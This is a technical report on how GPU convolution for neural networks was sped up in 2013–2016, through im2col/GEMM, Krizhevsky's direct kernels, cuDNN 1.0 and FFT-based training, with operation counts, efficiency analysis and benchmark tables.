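# Fast convolution algorithms on GPUs, 2013–2016: FFT, Winograd and hand-tuned assembly kernels

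## Convolution layers, GPU speed and the three parts of a speedup

A convolutional neural network is a machine learning model, used mainly for images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Most of these layers slide small arrays of learned weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. Such networks became the standard method for image recognition after 2012, when one won the yearly ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Training them was slow. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, needed two to three weeks to train a single network on four graphics processors (GPUs).

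Convolution takes up most of that time. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers at New York University, Facebook, the start-up Nervana Systems and the chip maker Nvidia, among others, found ways to compute the same convolutions several times faster on the same chips. Some reduced the amount of arithmetic, either with Fourier transforms or with filtering algorithms that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd had published by 1980. Others kept the arithmetic the same but wrote their programs in the GPU's native instructions, so that less of the chip sat idle. Meanwhile, Nvidia kept releasing faster chips. A training time published in these years usually reflects all three effects, and we need some notation to separate them.

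### One layer and its operation count

A convolution layer receives a minibatch of N images, the group that the network processes together in one training step. Each image has C channels. At the entrance to the network these are red, green and blue; deeper in, there are often hundreds, each holding the output of one filter from the layer before. A channel is a grid of H × H pixels, and the layer has K filters of R × R weights per input channel. (Rectangular images and filters work the same way.) To get one output value, the layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products over all channels. In the notation of Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, with D for the images, G for the filters and Y for the output:

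$$Y(i,k,x,y) = \sum_{c,\,u,\,v} G(k,c,u,v) \times D(i,c,x+u,y+v)$$

Here i picks the image, k the filter, and x and y the position. The sum runs over all C channels (c) and over the R columns and R rows of the filter (u and v). Computing every output as this plain sum is direct convolution. Each output takes C × R² multiplications and about as many additions. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, gives the work of the whole layer:

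$$W = 2 \times N \times K \times C \times R^2 \times H_{out}^2$$

H_out is the width of the output. It equals H if the layer pads the image with a border of zeros and moves the filter one pixel at a time. The step size is called the stride, and it can be larger than one pixel.

The first layer of VGG, the network that Simonyan and Zisserman trained, has 3 input channels, 64 filters of 3×3 and images of 224×224 pixels. Each output requires 27 multiplications and 27 additions, or 54 FLOPs. One image produces 64 × 224 × 224 outputs, about 3.2 million, so the layer needs 0.17 billion FLOPs per image. The second layer has the same image size and number of filters but 64 input channels, so it needs 3.7 billion. All 16 convolution layers of the 19-layer version need 39 billion in total.

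He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of two, so they put the same network at 19.6 billion FLOPs. This difference alone can make comparisons between papers wrong by a factor of two.

Training runs three convolutions per layer at every step. The forward pass computes the layer's outputs. Training then compares the network's final output with the correct answer and passes the error back through the layers. In the data-gradient pass, a layer convolves the incoming errors with flipped copies of its filters to get the errors for the layer before it. In the weight-gradient pass, it convolves its inputs with the incoming errors to compute how each weight should change. This last convolution is unusual because the errors act as a filter as large as the image, and the output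 is only R × R.

At stride 1 the three passes need the same number of multiply-adds, so a training step should take about three times as long as a forward pass. The GitHub user jcjohnson measured about this ratio in *cnn-benchmarks*. The 19-layer VGG took 48 milliseconds forward and 99 backward on a 2016 Titan X, with 16 images per minibatch.

### Why a GPU rarely reaches its peak

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, or cores, each of which can finish one multiply-add per clock cycle. Nvidia groups them into multiprocessors. In the Maxwell generation, which includes most of the GPUs in this report, a multiprocessor has 128 cores. It also has 65,536 registers, which hold one 32-bit number each and feed the cores directly, and 96 KB of shared memory, through which threads exchange data. The card's main memory holds gigabytes but is much slower.

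A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, a word that much of the literature also uses for a filter. Its threads run in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. According to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Maxwell*, each multiprocessor has four schedulers, and each scheduler sends instructions to its own set of 32 cores. To keep all the cores busy, every scheduler needs a warp with an arithmetic instruction ready on every cycle.

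Main memory cannot supply data at that rate. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists the K40, a data-centre card, at 5,040 billion FLOPs per second, with a memory bandwidth of 288 GB per second. The cores could perform 70 FLOPs in the time one 32-bit number takes to arrive. A kernel that fetched both operands of every multiply-add from main memory would therefore run at about 1.4% of the card's peak.

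Convolution at least reuses its data heavily. In the second layer of VGG each input pixel meets 64 filters in nine positions, so a single load can serve 576 multiply-adds, provided that the kernel keeps the number close to the cores in the meantime. Several things make this hard in practice:

- Registers are scarce. A multiprocessor can hold up to 64 warps, so that some can compute while others wait for data, but with 64 warps each thread gets only 32 registers. A thread may use up to 255, enough to keep a good-sized tile of results at hand. In that case only eight warps fit.
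- Working out where the next pixel lies takes integer instructions, and these occupy cores that could otherwise be doing useful FLOPs.
- Layer sizes don't divide evenly. A kernel that handles filters in blocks of 64 takes as long over 96 filters as over 128.

Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014) reported in *cuDNN* that the first release of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of deep learning kernels, reached 23% to 35% of peak on the K40, depending on the layer, and 30% to 51% on the newer GTX 980.

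### Run time as a product of three factors

Most comparisons from these years consist of run times. Soumith Chintala, posting as soumith, in *convnet-benchmarks*, clocked a full forward and backward pass of popular ImageNet networks in one library after another. Andrew Lavin (2015), in *maxDNN*, a paper he wrote at eBay Research Labs that January, objected that run time and throughput conflate "algorithm complexity, computational efficiency, and device peak throughput". His three quantities fit into one identity:

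$$\text{run time} = \frac{W}{r \times e \times P}$$

W is the FLOP count of direct convolution, as above. The arithmetic reduction r is W divided by the FLOPs the method actually performs, so it is 1 for direct convolution and greater than 1 for an algorithm that needs fewer FLOPs. P is the chip's peak speed in FLOPs per second, and the efficiency e is the share of P that the kernel reaches on the arithmetic it actually performs. The identity holds by definition, since the method performs W / r FLOPs at e × P FLOPs per second.

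Suppose a layer needs 600 billion FLOPs by direct convolution and the chip peaks at 6 trillion FLOPs per second (6 TFLOPS). The numbers below are invented. The last column is effective throughput (the FLOPs of direct convolution divided by the run time), which equals r × e × P.

| Case | r | e | P (TFLOPS) | Run time | Effective TFLOPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary direct kernel | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 200 ms | 3.0 |
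| Hand-tuned direct kernel | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 111 ms | 5.4 |
| Fast algorithm, rough kernel | 2.5 | 0.4 | 6 | 100 ms | 6.0 |
| Fast algorithm, tuned kernel | 2.5 | 0.6 | 6 | 67 ms | 9.0 |
| Ordinary direct kernel, new chip | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 100 ms | 6.0 |

Two of the rows show a time of 100 milliseconds, one through better mathematics and the other through a new chip, so the time alone does not reveal the cause of the speedup. The tuned fast algorithm reaches 9 effective TFLOPS on a chip that can execute only 6, because effective throughput also counts the arithmetic that the algorithm skipped. Lavin and Gray reported their speeds in this unit, which allows a fair comparison between methods on the same chip.

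The factors multiply, so an algorithm that halves the arithmetic gains nothing if its kernel is half as efficient. A higher r often comes with a lower e, because fast algorithms tend to replace one large regular computation with several smaller steps that move more data.

Simonyan and Zisserman's training run allows a rough estimate of the fraction of peak speed reached in practice. They trained for 370,000 steps of 256 images. At three passes per image and 39 billion FLOPs per pass, the 19-layer network needed about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They used four Titan Black cards, each with a peak of about 5.1 TFLOPS, calculated from the core count and base clock in AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX Titan X Review*. At full peak, training would have taken a little over six days. If the 19-layer network was the one that took three weeks, the system ran at around 30% of peak. That time includes other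 layers and traffic between the cards, so the convolution kernels themselves probably ran somewhat closer to peak.

If a profiler measures e by counting every executed floating-point instruction, wasted instructions raise e. For example, a kernel with room for 128 filters wastes instructions on 32 empty places when it processes only 96. Lavin counted only the FLOPs that direct convolution requires. This moves the waste from r into e without changing their product. He also measured time in clock cycles instead of seconds, because a GPU's clock speed can drift while a kernel runs.

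P also depends on which clock speed is used. Peak throughput is 2 × cores × clock speed, and Nvidia specifies both a guaranteed base clock and a higher boost clock for when heat and power allow. The 4.5 TFLOPS Nvidia announced for the GTX Titan in 2013 uses the base clock, while the 11 TFLOPS it advertised for the 2016 Titan X uses the boost clock. Comparing these figures gives a hardware gain of 2.4 times, slightly more than the 2.3 times given by matching clocks. The cuDNN paper similarly uses the base-clock peak for the K40 but nearly the boost-clock peak for the GTX 980. With the boost-clock peak, the K40's best layer reaches 30% of peak throughput instead of 35%.

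The table gives both peaks for 32-bit arithmetic (fp32), calculated from the core counts and clock speeds in Smith (2016), in *NVIDIA Announces “NVIDIA Titan X” Video Card*, and in the AnandTech and Nvidia specifications above. Nvidia used the name Titan X for two quite different chips.

| GPU | Generation | Year | Cores | Peak at base clock (TFLOPS) | Peak at boost clock (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
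| GTX Titan | Kepler | 2013 | 2,688 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Tesla K40 | Kepler | 2013 | 2,880 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| GTX 980 | Maxwell | 2014 | 2,048 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Maxwell Titan X | Maxwell | 2015 | 3,072 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Pascal Titan X | Pascal | 2016 | 3,584 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Tesla P100 (NVLink version) | Pascal | 2016 | 3,584 | 9.5 | 10.6 |

### The test networks and their shrinking filters

How large r can get depends on the layer, and above all on the size of its filters. Five ImageNet entries served as the usual test cases:

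- AlexNet, the 2012 winner by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, has five convolution layers: one with 11×11 filters at stride 4, one with 5×5 filters and three with 3×3.
- OverFeat, with which Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, won the 2013 contest for locating objects, has the same sequence of filter sizes in its faster version, but more channels.
- VGG (2014) has 3×3 filters in every convolution layer, apart from one variant that adds a few 1×1 layers.
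- GoogLeNet, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, opens with 7×7 filters and then runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, on a budget of 1.5 billion multiply-adds per image.
- ResNet, the 2015 winner by He and colleagues, also opens with 7×7 filters. The rest are 3×3, joined by 1×1 filters in the versions with 50 to 152 layers.

Simonyan and Zisserman had good reasons to use small filters. Three 3×3 layers in a row cover the same 7×7 patch of the image as a single 7×7 layer, but with C channels throughout they need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they apply a nonlinear function three times instead of once. Replacing each pair of 3×3 layers in one of their networks with a single 5×5 layer also raised its top-1 error by 7%.

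Smaller filters leave fast algorithms fewer multiplications to save. For each output, direct convolution uses R² multiplications for every pairing of a filter with an input channel: 121 for an 11×11 filter, 25 for 5×5 and 9 for 3×3. Lavin and Gray compare this with the number a fast algorithm needs, which is always more than one for filters wider than a single pixel. R² is therefore an upper limit on r, and the move from 5×5 to 3×3 filters lowered that limit from 25 to 9. Real algorithms fall far short of the limit because they also have to transform the data into another form and back.

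Fourier methods could save less arithmetic on the 11×11 layers than the filter size suggests, because these layers use a stride of 4. At that stride, direct convolution computes only one in 16 of the possible outputs, while a Fourier method normally computes all of them and discards the unneeded ones. This lowers the maximum saving from a factor of 121 to under 8.

Fourier methods work best with large filters, but by the time they ran well on GPUs, the leading networks had moved to small ones. Winograd's algorithms do well on 3×3 filters. Neither approach can reduce the number of multiplications for 1×1 filters, which account for nearly half of the multiply-adds in a typical block of the 50-layer ResNet. A 1×1 convolution is a matrix multiplication, so unless a faster matrix multiplication algorithm is used, only a more efficient kernel or a better chip will speed it up.

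## Convolution as matrix multiplication: cuda-convnet, Caffe and the first cuDNN

Larger filters can use matrix multiplication too, once a program has rearranged the image. Much of the deep learning software of 2014 used this method because matrix multiplication already ran fast on almost every chip. The standard routine, GEMM (general matrix multiplication), is part of BLAS, a collection of linear algebra routines that dates from 1979. Programmers had spent decades tuning GEMM for scientific computing, and Nvidia's cuBLAS library provides a GPU version. The Fourier and Winograd methods had to outperform both this approach and its main rival, Alex Krizhevsky's handwritten direct kernels.

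### Unrolling an image

Take a 4×4 image with one channel, its pixels numbered 1 to 16 row by row, and a single 3×3 filter. At stride 1 and without padding, the filter fits in four positions, so the output is 2×2. The program copies the nine pixels under each position into a column of a new matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&5&6\\2&3&6&7\\3&4&7&8\\5&6&9&10\\6&7&10&11\\7&8&11&12\\9&10&13&14\\10&11&14&15\\11&12&15&16\end{pmatrix}$$

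The nine weights of the filter, read in the same order, form a row. Multiplying that row by this matrix gives the four outputs, each a sum of nine products. Programmers call the copying step im2col, for "image to column".

In a full layer, each of the K filters adds a row to the filter matrix, each further channel adds R² rows to the pixel matrix, and each further image adds more columns. The layer becomes one product:

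$$(K \times CR^2) \cdot (CR^2 \times N H_{out}^2) = (K \times N H_{out}^2)$$

This takes 2 × K × CR² × N × H_out² FLOPs, the same W as direct convolution. Unrolling therefore leaves r at 1, and any gain must come from e.

The other two training passes are also matrix products, with the same FLOP count as the forward pass. The weight-gradient pass multiplies the incoming errors by the transposed pixel matrix. The data-gradient pass multiplies the transposed filter matrix by the errors, which yields one value for every entry of the pixel matrix. A step called col2im then sums the values that belong to copies of the same pixel.

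Matrix multiplication is fast because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads. In *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, Warden (2015) describes a typical layer as a 256 × 1,152 matrix times a 1,152 × 192 matrix. This multiplication takes 113 million FLOPs, and the two input matrices and the output hold about 565,000 numbers. If each number is read from or written to main memory only once, that is 200 FLOPs per number. The K40 needs about 70 FLOPs per number to keep its cores busy. The ratio is lower for smaller matrices.

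A single well-tuned GEMM can serve nearly every layer of a network, even though the layers differ in shape. Chetlur and colleagues point out that the matrix sizes depend on products of the layer's dimensions. Early layers often have few channels and large filters, and late layers often have many channels and small filters, but the product C × R² is usually fairly large in both. The first layer of VGG is an exception, with C × R² = 3 × 9 = 27.

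### What the copies cost

In the example, 16 pixels became 36 entries. The four middle pixels appear four times each, the eight non-corner edge pixels twice, and the four corners once. In a large image at stride 1, nearly every pixel appears R² times. The input to VGG's second layer takes 12.8 MB per image in fp32, or 116 MB when unrolled. Unrolling a minibatch of 128 images takes 14.8 GB, more than the 12 GB of memory on a K40.

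A program can avoid this by unrolling one image at a time and reusing the workspace, but then the matrices are smaller. The last convolution layers of VGG have 14×14 outputs, so a single image produces only 196 columns, too few to use a large GPU well. The program also has to write the unrolled matrix to main memory and read it back.

The small matrices seem to have slowed convolution more than the copying did. In *Performance Analysis of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016) profiled seven implementations on a K40. In Caffe, the best known of the programs that unroll, GEMM took 87% of the time of a convolution layer, and im2col and col2im took most of the rest. Eliminating the copying would have made Caffe at most 1.15 times as fast. In *Caffe-Batch merge guide*, Xiong (2014) offered a patch that sped up Caffe's convolution over minibatches, typically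 by 1.33 times.

### From document processing to Caffe

Chellapilla, Puri and Simard used this method in 2006, before the deep learning boom. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, they unrolled the forward and backward passes of character-recognition networks. With BLAS on a CPU, this made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. A GPU version, written as a pixel shader (a type of program meant for drawing graphics), made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

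Caffe brought the method to a much larger audience. Yangqing Jia wrote this open-source framework as a graduate student at Berkeley, and its project page, BAIR's *Caffe*, describes the 2006 work as an independent exploration of the same idea. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) reported in *Caffe* that the framework could process over 40 million images a day on a single K40 or Titan GPU. Many vision researchers built on it because they could describe a network in a text file and start from published, pretrained models. Simonyan and Zisserman derived their VGG training code from it. Torch and Theano also had convolution implementations that unrolled images and called GEMM.

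### Krizhevsky's direct kernels

Krizhevsky began *cuda-convnet* in 2011 for Fermi GPUs, the generation before Kepler, and trained AlexNet with it. *cuda-convnet* computes convolutions directly, without building an unrolled matrix, and much of its speed comes from the order in which it stores the data.

Caffe stores images one after another, and each image channel by channel. *3x faster convolutions in Theano* (Dieleman, 2014) explains that cuda-convnet orders its data by channel, row, column and then image. In a minibatch of 128 images, the top-left red pixels of all the images sit next to each other in memory, followed by the red pixels to their right. A warp can then fetch the same pixel of 32 different images in one efficient access, with one address calculation for all of them. A larger stride only changes which pixel comes next, so it doesn't reduce efficiency. Padding takes no extra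 memory.

Dieleman swapped these kernels into a Theano tutorial that trains a small network on handwritten digits. Training time fell from 110 to 34 minutes on a laptop GPU, and from 13.2 to 4.8 minutes on a GTX 680. The cards were the same before and after and so was the network, so nearly all of this gain of about three times was efficiency. (Dieleman also replaced the pooling layers, which shrink the image between convolutions.)

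The kernels accepted only certain shapes:

- The number of filters had to be a multiple of 16. Dieleman's tutorial originally had layers of 20 and 50 filters, which became 32 and 64.
- Filters had to be square.
- For training, the number of input channels had to be 1, 2, 3 or a multiple of 4.
- Any minibatch size worked, but multiples of 128 worked best.

In 2014 Krizhevsky released *cuda-convnet2*, which was tuned for Kepler and could use several GPUs. Earlier that year, in April, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (Krizhevsky, 2014) described the multi-GPU method and reported that a variant of AlexNet took 98 hours to train on one K20, a Kepler card. The paper cites another group's program that took 227 hours for the same number of passes over the data on a GTX Titan, a faster card of the same generation. The two networks differ by only 2.4% in their number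 of connections, so better software had made training 2.3 times as fast even on a slower card.

Li and colleagues found that cuda-convnet2 used the least memory of the seven implementations in every test. Each of its threads uses 116 registers, which leaves room for only 17 of the 64 possible warps, but it was still among the fastest programs of its time on minibatches of 128.

Chetlur and colleagues found that it performed poorly on minibatches of 64 images or fewer. Each GPU gets 64 images when four share a minibatch of 256, as in the training of VGG. Giving each GPU 128 images instead makes the total minibatch larger, which can reduce accuracy. When Krizhevsky went from one GPU with 128 images to eight with 1,024 in total, the top-1 error rose from 42.3% to 43.3%. Using a minibatch of 128 in the fully connected layers reversed a little under half of that increase.

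### cuDNN 1.0: unrolling on the chip

Nvidia released cuDNN in September 2014. The launch post, *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*, described the goal as matching the speed of the fastest GEMM-based routines while using much less memory. Chetlur and colleagues considered direct kernels like Krizhevsky's, but argued that good speed across all 11 parameters of a convolution would take many specialised versions, each of which Nvidia would have to rewrite for future chips. They ruled out Fourier transforms because these need a lot of memory and handle strides poorly.

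Their solution builds on how a GPU multiplies matrices. GEMM divides the output matrix into tiles of fixed size and gives each to a group of threads. The threads read a piece of each input matrix into on-chip memory, multiply the two pieces, add the result to a running total and move on to the next pair. While they compute, the GPU loads the next pieces from main memory.

At any moment, then, the multiplication needs only a small piece of the unrolled matrix. cuDNN builds that piece in on-chip memory directly from the original image, and the full matrix never exists. For each entry, a thread works out which pixel belongs there. Suppose it needs row 5, column 2 of the matrix above, counting from zero:

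1. The filter is three wide. Dividing 5 by 3 gives 1, remainder 2, so the entry belongs to row 1, column 2 of the filter.
2. The output is two wide. Dividing 2 by 2 gives 1, remainder 0, so it belongs to the output in row 1, column 0.
3. Adding the two positions gives row 2, column 2 of the image, which is pixel 11.

With more channels and images, further divisions pick out the channel and the image. Integer division is slow on a GPU, but the divisors stay the same for the whole layer, so cuDNN replaces each division with a multiplication and a bit shift. The kernel still executes more instructions than a plain GEMM, but it needs no workspace, handles the whole minibatch as one large product, and accepts any stride, filter shape or memory order.

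Chetlur and colleagues compared the three programs on a K40 in October 2014, averaging over five test layers. Depending on the minibatch size, cuDNN ran at 1.0 to 1.41 times the speed of Caffe and 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2. Its advantage over cuda-convnet2 was at the smaller sizes. With only 16 images per minibatch, cuDNN reached 86% of its maximum speed. Using cuDNN inside Caffe made training a standard ImageNet model 1.36 times as fast.

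All five test layers use stride 1, and cuDNN did worse on real networks. Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues (2014) timed the three passes of all convolution layers on a K40 in *Fast Convolutional Nets with fbfft*. AlexNet took 469 milliseconds with cuDNN 1.0 and 307 with Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet2, while the fast version of OverFeat took 1,601 and 1,283. They still chose cuDNN as their main baseline because direct kernels beat unrolling on only a small subset of layer shapes, such as those with large minibatches.

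### The same library on a newer chip

Chetlur and colleagues also ran the five layers on a GTX 980, from the Maxwell generation. Every layer has a minibatch of 128.

| Layer | Input channels | Image width | Filters | K40 (TFLOPS) | GTX 980 (TFLOPS) | Speedup | e on K40 | e on GTX 980 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 128 | 96 of 11×11 | 0.99 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 23% | 30% |
| 2 | 96 | 64 | 128 of 9×9 | 1.52 | 2.49 | 1.64 | 35% | 51% |
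| 3 | 128 | 32 | 128 of 9×9 | 1.51 | 2.42 | 1.60 | 35% | 49% |
| 4 | 128 | 16 | 128 of 7×7 | 1.38 | 2.19 | 1.59 | 32% | 45% |
| 5 | 128 | 13 | 384 of 3×3 | 1.01 | 1.87 | 1.85 | 24% | 38% |

The percentages are based on peaks of 4.29 TFLOPS for the K40 and 4.95 for the GTX 980, a rise of 15%. Layer 1 sped up by 47% and layer 5 by 85%, so most of the gain came from higher efficiency. At their boost clocks, both cards peak at about 5.0 TFLOPS, so by that measure the entire gain came from efficiency.

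The chip's layout is probably part of the explanation. A Kepler multiprocessor has 192 cores, enough for six warps at once, but only four schedulers. To fill all the cores, some schedulers must issue two independent instructions in the same cycle, and a kernel that never has two ready can use at most two thirds of the cores. On Maxwell, one instruction per scheduler is enough. Maxwell also doubled the shared memory per multiprocessor. Some of the gain may also come from code that Nvidia tuned separately for Maxwell.

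Better hardware can therefore raise e as well as P. Crediting the new chip only with its increase in peak speed would count most of this gain as a software improvement, even though the user changed only the card.

A perfect direct kernel would have run these layers 2.9 to 4.3 times as fast as cuDNN on the K40, and 2.0 to 3.3 times as fast on the GTX 980. Chetlur and colleagues acknowledged that their convolutions were slower than plain matrix multiplication and hoped to narrow the gap. But Caffe, cuda-convnet2 and cuDNN 1.0 all perform every FLOP of direct convolution, so r is fixed at 1 and even a perfect kernel could only reach the chip's peak.

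## The first FFT-based training of convolutional networks on a GPU (2013)

Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun (2013) used fast Fourier transforms (FFTs) to train convolutional networks with far less arithmetic than direct convolution needs. Their paper, *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs*, appeared nine months before Nvidia released cuDNN. On one layer, their program ran at 6.1 effective TFLOPS on a GTX Titan, which has a peak of 4.5 TFLOPS.

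### How convolution turns into multiplication

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, using one complex number per wave to record how strong it is and where it starts. When a filter slides along a single pure wave, the output is a weighted sum of shifted copies of that wave. This sum has the same frequency as the original wave, and only its strength and starting point can differ, so the filter multiplies each frequency by one complex number. This is the convolution theorem, which means that a signal can be convolved with a filter by transforming both, multiplying the results frequency by frequency, and transforming back.

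Direct convolution of the signal (1, 2, 3, 4) with the filter (1, 2) gives 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, then 8, then 11. The Fourier method pairs each frequency of the signal with the same frequency of the filter, so both must have the same length. Adding two zeros to the filter gives (1, 2, 0, 0).

| | Frequency 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal | 10 | −2 + 2i | −2 | −2 − 2i |
| Padded filter | 3 | 1 − 2i | −1 | 1 + 2i |
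| Product | 30 | −6 − 2i | 2 | −6 + 2i |

(The product uses the filter's complex conjugate, with the sign of i reversed, because convolution layers don't flip their filters as the textbook definition of convolution does.)

Transforming the last row back gives (5, 8, 11, 6). The first three values are correct. The fourth is wrong: it is 4×1 + 1×2, because the filter extends past the end of the signal and wraps around to the first entry. This happens because a discrete Fourier transform treats its input as one period of a repeating pattern, which makes the convolution circular. The program crops the values that wrap around. For an image of width H and a filter of width R, this leaves H − R + 1 outputs in each direction, the same as direct convolution without a zero border.

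The same method works for an image, with transforms along the rows and then along the columns. The program pads the filter with zeros to the size of the image. The two backward passes also fit into transforms of this size, as Vasilache and colleagues explain, and differ only in how much the program crops at the end. The weight-gradient pass takes no more computation than the others, despite its very large filter.

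Computing the Fourier transform of n numbers directly from its definition takes about n² multiplications. The FFT algorithm that Cooley and Tukey published in 1965 splits the list into its even and odd entries, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It transforms each half by the same method, splitting until only single numbers remain. Each of the log₂ n levels of splitting takes about n steps in total, so the work grows as n log n.

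### Sharing the cost of the transforms

For a single image and a single small filter, FFT-based convolution usually takes more operations than direct convolution. Dubout and Fleuret (2012), in *Exact Acceleration of Linear Object Detectors*, estimate about 2.5 × H² × log₂ H² FLOPs for one transform of an H × H image and 4 × H² for the pointwise products. For a 32×32 image, each transform takes 25,600 FLOPs. Two forward transforms, the products and one inverse transform take about 81,000 in total, compared with 66,000 for direct convolution with a 7×7 filter.

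A convolutional layer convolves every image in a minibatch with every filter. With 96 input channels, 256 filters and a minibatch of 128 images, there are 3.1 million pairings of an image channel with a filter channel, which would require 9.4 million transforms at three per pairing. The central idea of Mathieu and colleagues was to compute the transform of each image channel and filter channel once and reuse it. The transform of an image channel is used with all 256 filters, and the transform of a filter channel is used with all 128 images. The program also sums the products over the 96 input channels before applying the inverse transform, which gives the same result because the transform of a sum equals the sum of the transforms. It therefore needs one inverse transform per output channel of each image instead of 96.

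Only 69,632 transforms remain, an average of 567 FLOPs per pairing. With the products included, each pairing takes about 4,700 FLOPs instead of 66,000.

Parts of this idea were older. In 1999 Ben-Yacoub, Fasel and Lüttin, in *Fast Face Detection using MLP and FFT*, used Fourier transforms to scan photographs for faces with a small, already trained neural network. They treated the weights of each hidden neuron as a filter, transformed these filters in advance, and transformed each photograph only once for all of them. During training the filters change at every step, so they have to be transformed again each time. Mathieu and colleagues suggested that the networks of the 1990s had too few channels to make up for this extra work. The operation count supports their suggestion. With a single input channel there is nothing to add up before the inverse transform, so every pairing needs its own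 inverse transform. In the layer above, that alone would raise the work per pairing from 4,700 to about 30,000 FLOPs.

Dubout and Fleuret's object detectors applied 54 filters, most of them 6×6, to images with 32 feature channels, and they too summed the channels before transforming back. They predicted a 13-fold speedup from the operation count and measured a 7.4-fold speedup on a CPU over a baseline in hand-written assembly. In June 2013, their *Accelerated Training of Linear Object Detectors* reported that Fourier transforms also sped up the training of such detectors more than tenfold. Mathieu and colleagues' contribution was to apply Fourier transforms to all three passes of a multi-layer network, on a GPU.

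### Predicted and measured gains

In the notation used so far, with N images, C input channels and K filters, their operation counts for the forward pass are:

$$\text{direct} = N K C \times R^2 H_{out}^2$$

$$\text{Fourier} = 4\,N K C \times H^2 \; + \; 2a\,H^2 \log_2 H \times (NC + KC + NK)$$

The first term of the Fourier count covers the products, and the second covers the transforms. The constant a depends on the FFT program, and Dubout and Fleuret's estimate corresponds to a = 2.5. The filter width R does not appear in the Fourier count because a padded filter takes the same number of operations whatever its original size.

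For the layer above, with 7×7 filters and 32×32 images, the output is 26×26. Direct convolution takes 1.04 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds. The FFT method takes 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations for the products and about 0.2 × 10¹⁰ for the transforms, which predicts a speedup of about 7 times. On a GTX Titan, its forward pass took 34 milliseconds. That was 5.2 times as fast as a direct implementation in Torch, which took 178 milliseconds, and 6.5 times as fast as Krizhevsky's CudaConv kernels, which took 221.

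The prediction looks nearly right, but the count is probably too pessimistic about the arithmetic. It allows four multiplications at each of the 1,024 frequencies. In the small example, frequencies 1 and 3 mirror each other, and the transform of any list of real numbers has this symmetry. A program can skip about half of the frequencies, and Mathieu and colleagues did store only half. At 8 FLOPs per complex multiply-add, the products then take about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs, against 20.8 × 10¹⁰ for direct convolution. If the program used the symmetry in the multiplication as well, r was about 14:

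| Program | Forward pass (ms) | r | Effective TFLOPS | e |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CudaConv | 221 | 1 | 0.94 | 21% |
| Torch | 178 | 1 | 1.17 | 26% |
| FFT | 34 | 14 | 6.1 | 10% |

(Without the symmetry, r would be 7.5 and e 18%.) The program lost much of its saving in arithmetic to lower efficiency. The multiplication step is a more likely cause than memory bandwidth. It consists of hundreds of separate matrix products, one per frequency, and each multiplies a 128 × 96 matrix by a 96 × 256 matrix, which is small for a GPU. Memory bandwidth alone does not account for the loss, because writing this layer's 294 MB of transformed data once and reading it once takes 2 of the 34 milliseconds at the 288 GB per second that Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan 6 GB* lists for the card.

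With 3×3 filters and 16×16 images, the three passes together took 212 milliseconds with the FFT program and 215 with Torch, a little more than 1% apart. The output is 14×14, so direct convolution takes 9 × 196 = 1,764 multiply-adds per pairing, or 3,528 FLOPs. The frequency-domain products alone take 1,024 FLOPs, even though symmetry halves their number. That caps r, the ratio of direct to FFT operations, at 3.4. An FFT program with 10% efficiency needs an r of at least 2.6 to match a direct one with 26%.

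In a whole network, which mixes both kinds of layer, one training iteration took 867 milliseconds with the FFT program and 1,756 and 2,495 milliseconds with the two direct programs. The FFT program was therefore 2.0 and 2.9 times as fast, which is the fairest measure of what a user would have noticed. However, the direct programs used only about a quarter of the chip's capacity on the 7×7 layer, so better direct kernels could have closed much of the gap.

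The FFT results differed from those of direct convolution by 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, which Mathieu and colleagues attributed to rounding and considered acceptable. Direct convolution also rounds, so this difference does not show which method is less accurate. Dubout and Fleuret compared both methods with a double-precision calculation and found a maximum error of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the Fourier method and 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the direct one.

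### A custom transform, and a second attempt with Nvidia's

Mathieu and colleagues wrote their own Cooley-Tukey code in CUDA because Nvidia's FFT library, cuFFT, spread the work of each transform over the GPU. That suits a few large transforms, but a convolution layer needs tens of thousands of small ones. Their code ran in parallel over channels and images as well as within each transform.

This may have been unnecessary. Dieleman's *Even faster convolutions in Theano using FFTs* (2014) reported good results with cuFFT's batched mode, which runs many transforms of the same size at once. Dieleman wondered whether Nvidia had added this mode only recently. The program was written in pure Python around Nvidia's libraries and used a batched complex matrix routine in cuBLAS for the multiplication step. On a GTX 680, it was faster than cuda-convnet on all five layer shapes tested, with speedups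 of 1.34 to 3.59 times.

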